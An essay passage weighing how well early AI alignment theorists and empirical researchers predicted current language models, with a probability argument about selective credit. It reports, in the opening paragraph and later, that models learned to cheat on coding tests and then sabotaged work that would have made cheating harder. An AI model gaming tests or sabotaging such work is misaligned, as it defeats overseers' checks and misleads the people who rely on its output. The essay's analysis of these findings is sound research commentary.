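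A bad reward in one task can also affect a model's behavior in others. According to Gleave, researchers at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat in realistic coding tasks also misbehaved in other ways, such as sabotaging work, as a coding agent, that would have made later cheating harder. Steinhardt had warned that learned systems are monolithic, so a change to one part upsets others, but he was thinking of accuracy. Amodei and colleagues treated each bad reward as a problem for its own task.

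Almost everyone also assumed that designers would settle the machine's goal before switching it on. Users of a language model give it a new goal in every request, and small changes in wording can affect whether the model cheats.

Finally, Yudkowsky was wrong about whether people would work on teaching machines how to learn values. In 2013 Steinhardt suggested that they would have plenty of incentive to do so, even before AI surpassed humans. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky said he expected that would still be true in 30 years. In 2017 Christiano and Amodei were training agents on human preferences, and companies now do this routinely because customers want models that follow instructions. This work is narrower than what Yudkowsky had in mind, but Steinhardt was right about the incentive.

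### The reply from the theorists

People who favoured theory can accept most of these verdicts and still claim that events have supported them. Their main complaint was that neural networks were opaque, and the success of language models doesn't show otherwise. At the end of 2025, Gleave agreed with the International AI Safety Report that no method could reliably prevent unsafe outputs, even blatant ones such as cheating on tests.

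In an online discussion in 2022, one defender of this view said that experimenting on deep-learning systems hadn't taught people much about alignment. He thought a more competent civilisation would have avoided giant opaque networks and looked early for kinds of AI that were easier to align. It would still have done many experiments, but on systems chosen for what people could learn from them. Someone objected that people who judge the future by how competent civilisation looks might also have predicted that nuclear weapons would destroy it.

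The claim about experiments was stronger in 2022 than it is now. Since then, researchers have found that AI systems cheat more on harder tasks, that cheating can lead to sabotage, and that complex reasoning is easier to monitor than simple reasoning. Nobody had worked out these results from theory. MIRI's own report on reward hacking draws on this kind of evidence. But most of the discoveries are about how systems fail, and the remedies reduce failures without giving a reason to expect that they will work on much more capable systems. The theorists wanted such a reason, but their research hasn't supplied one either.

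In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Christiano claimed that systems like today's will be easier to align than MIRI thinks. That question is still undecided. He can point to models that mostly do what people ask, and MIRI can answer that these aren't yet the systems it was worried about.

### Choosing whom to count

It is easy to look back, pick out everyone who wrote about learning machines and conclude that they saw what was coming. I. J. Good also expected people to educate a machine, and he thought it would happen in 1978. Anyone who makes enough guesses will get some right. If 40 writers each made ten independent guesses, and each guess had a 20% chance of being right, the chance that a particular writer had at least one success would be

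$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%,$$

so about 36 of the 40 would have something worth quoting. Vague claims have an even better chance. "Machines will learn" was a safer prediction than any date or design, and it deserves less credit.

The two sides also overlapped. Muehlhauser, while he was running MIRI, and the speaker at a 2016 MIRI talk both allowed that general AI might come from machine learning. Christiano had himself worked on MIRI's kind of theory. In October 2013, when Yudkowsky and Steinhardt were arguing about smiling faces, he was writing a journal article, based on work from a MIRI workshop, about the mathematics of probability and logic. At that time, an observer would probably have grouped him with the theorists.
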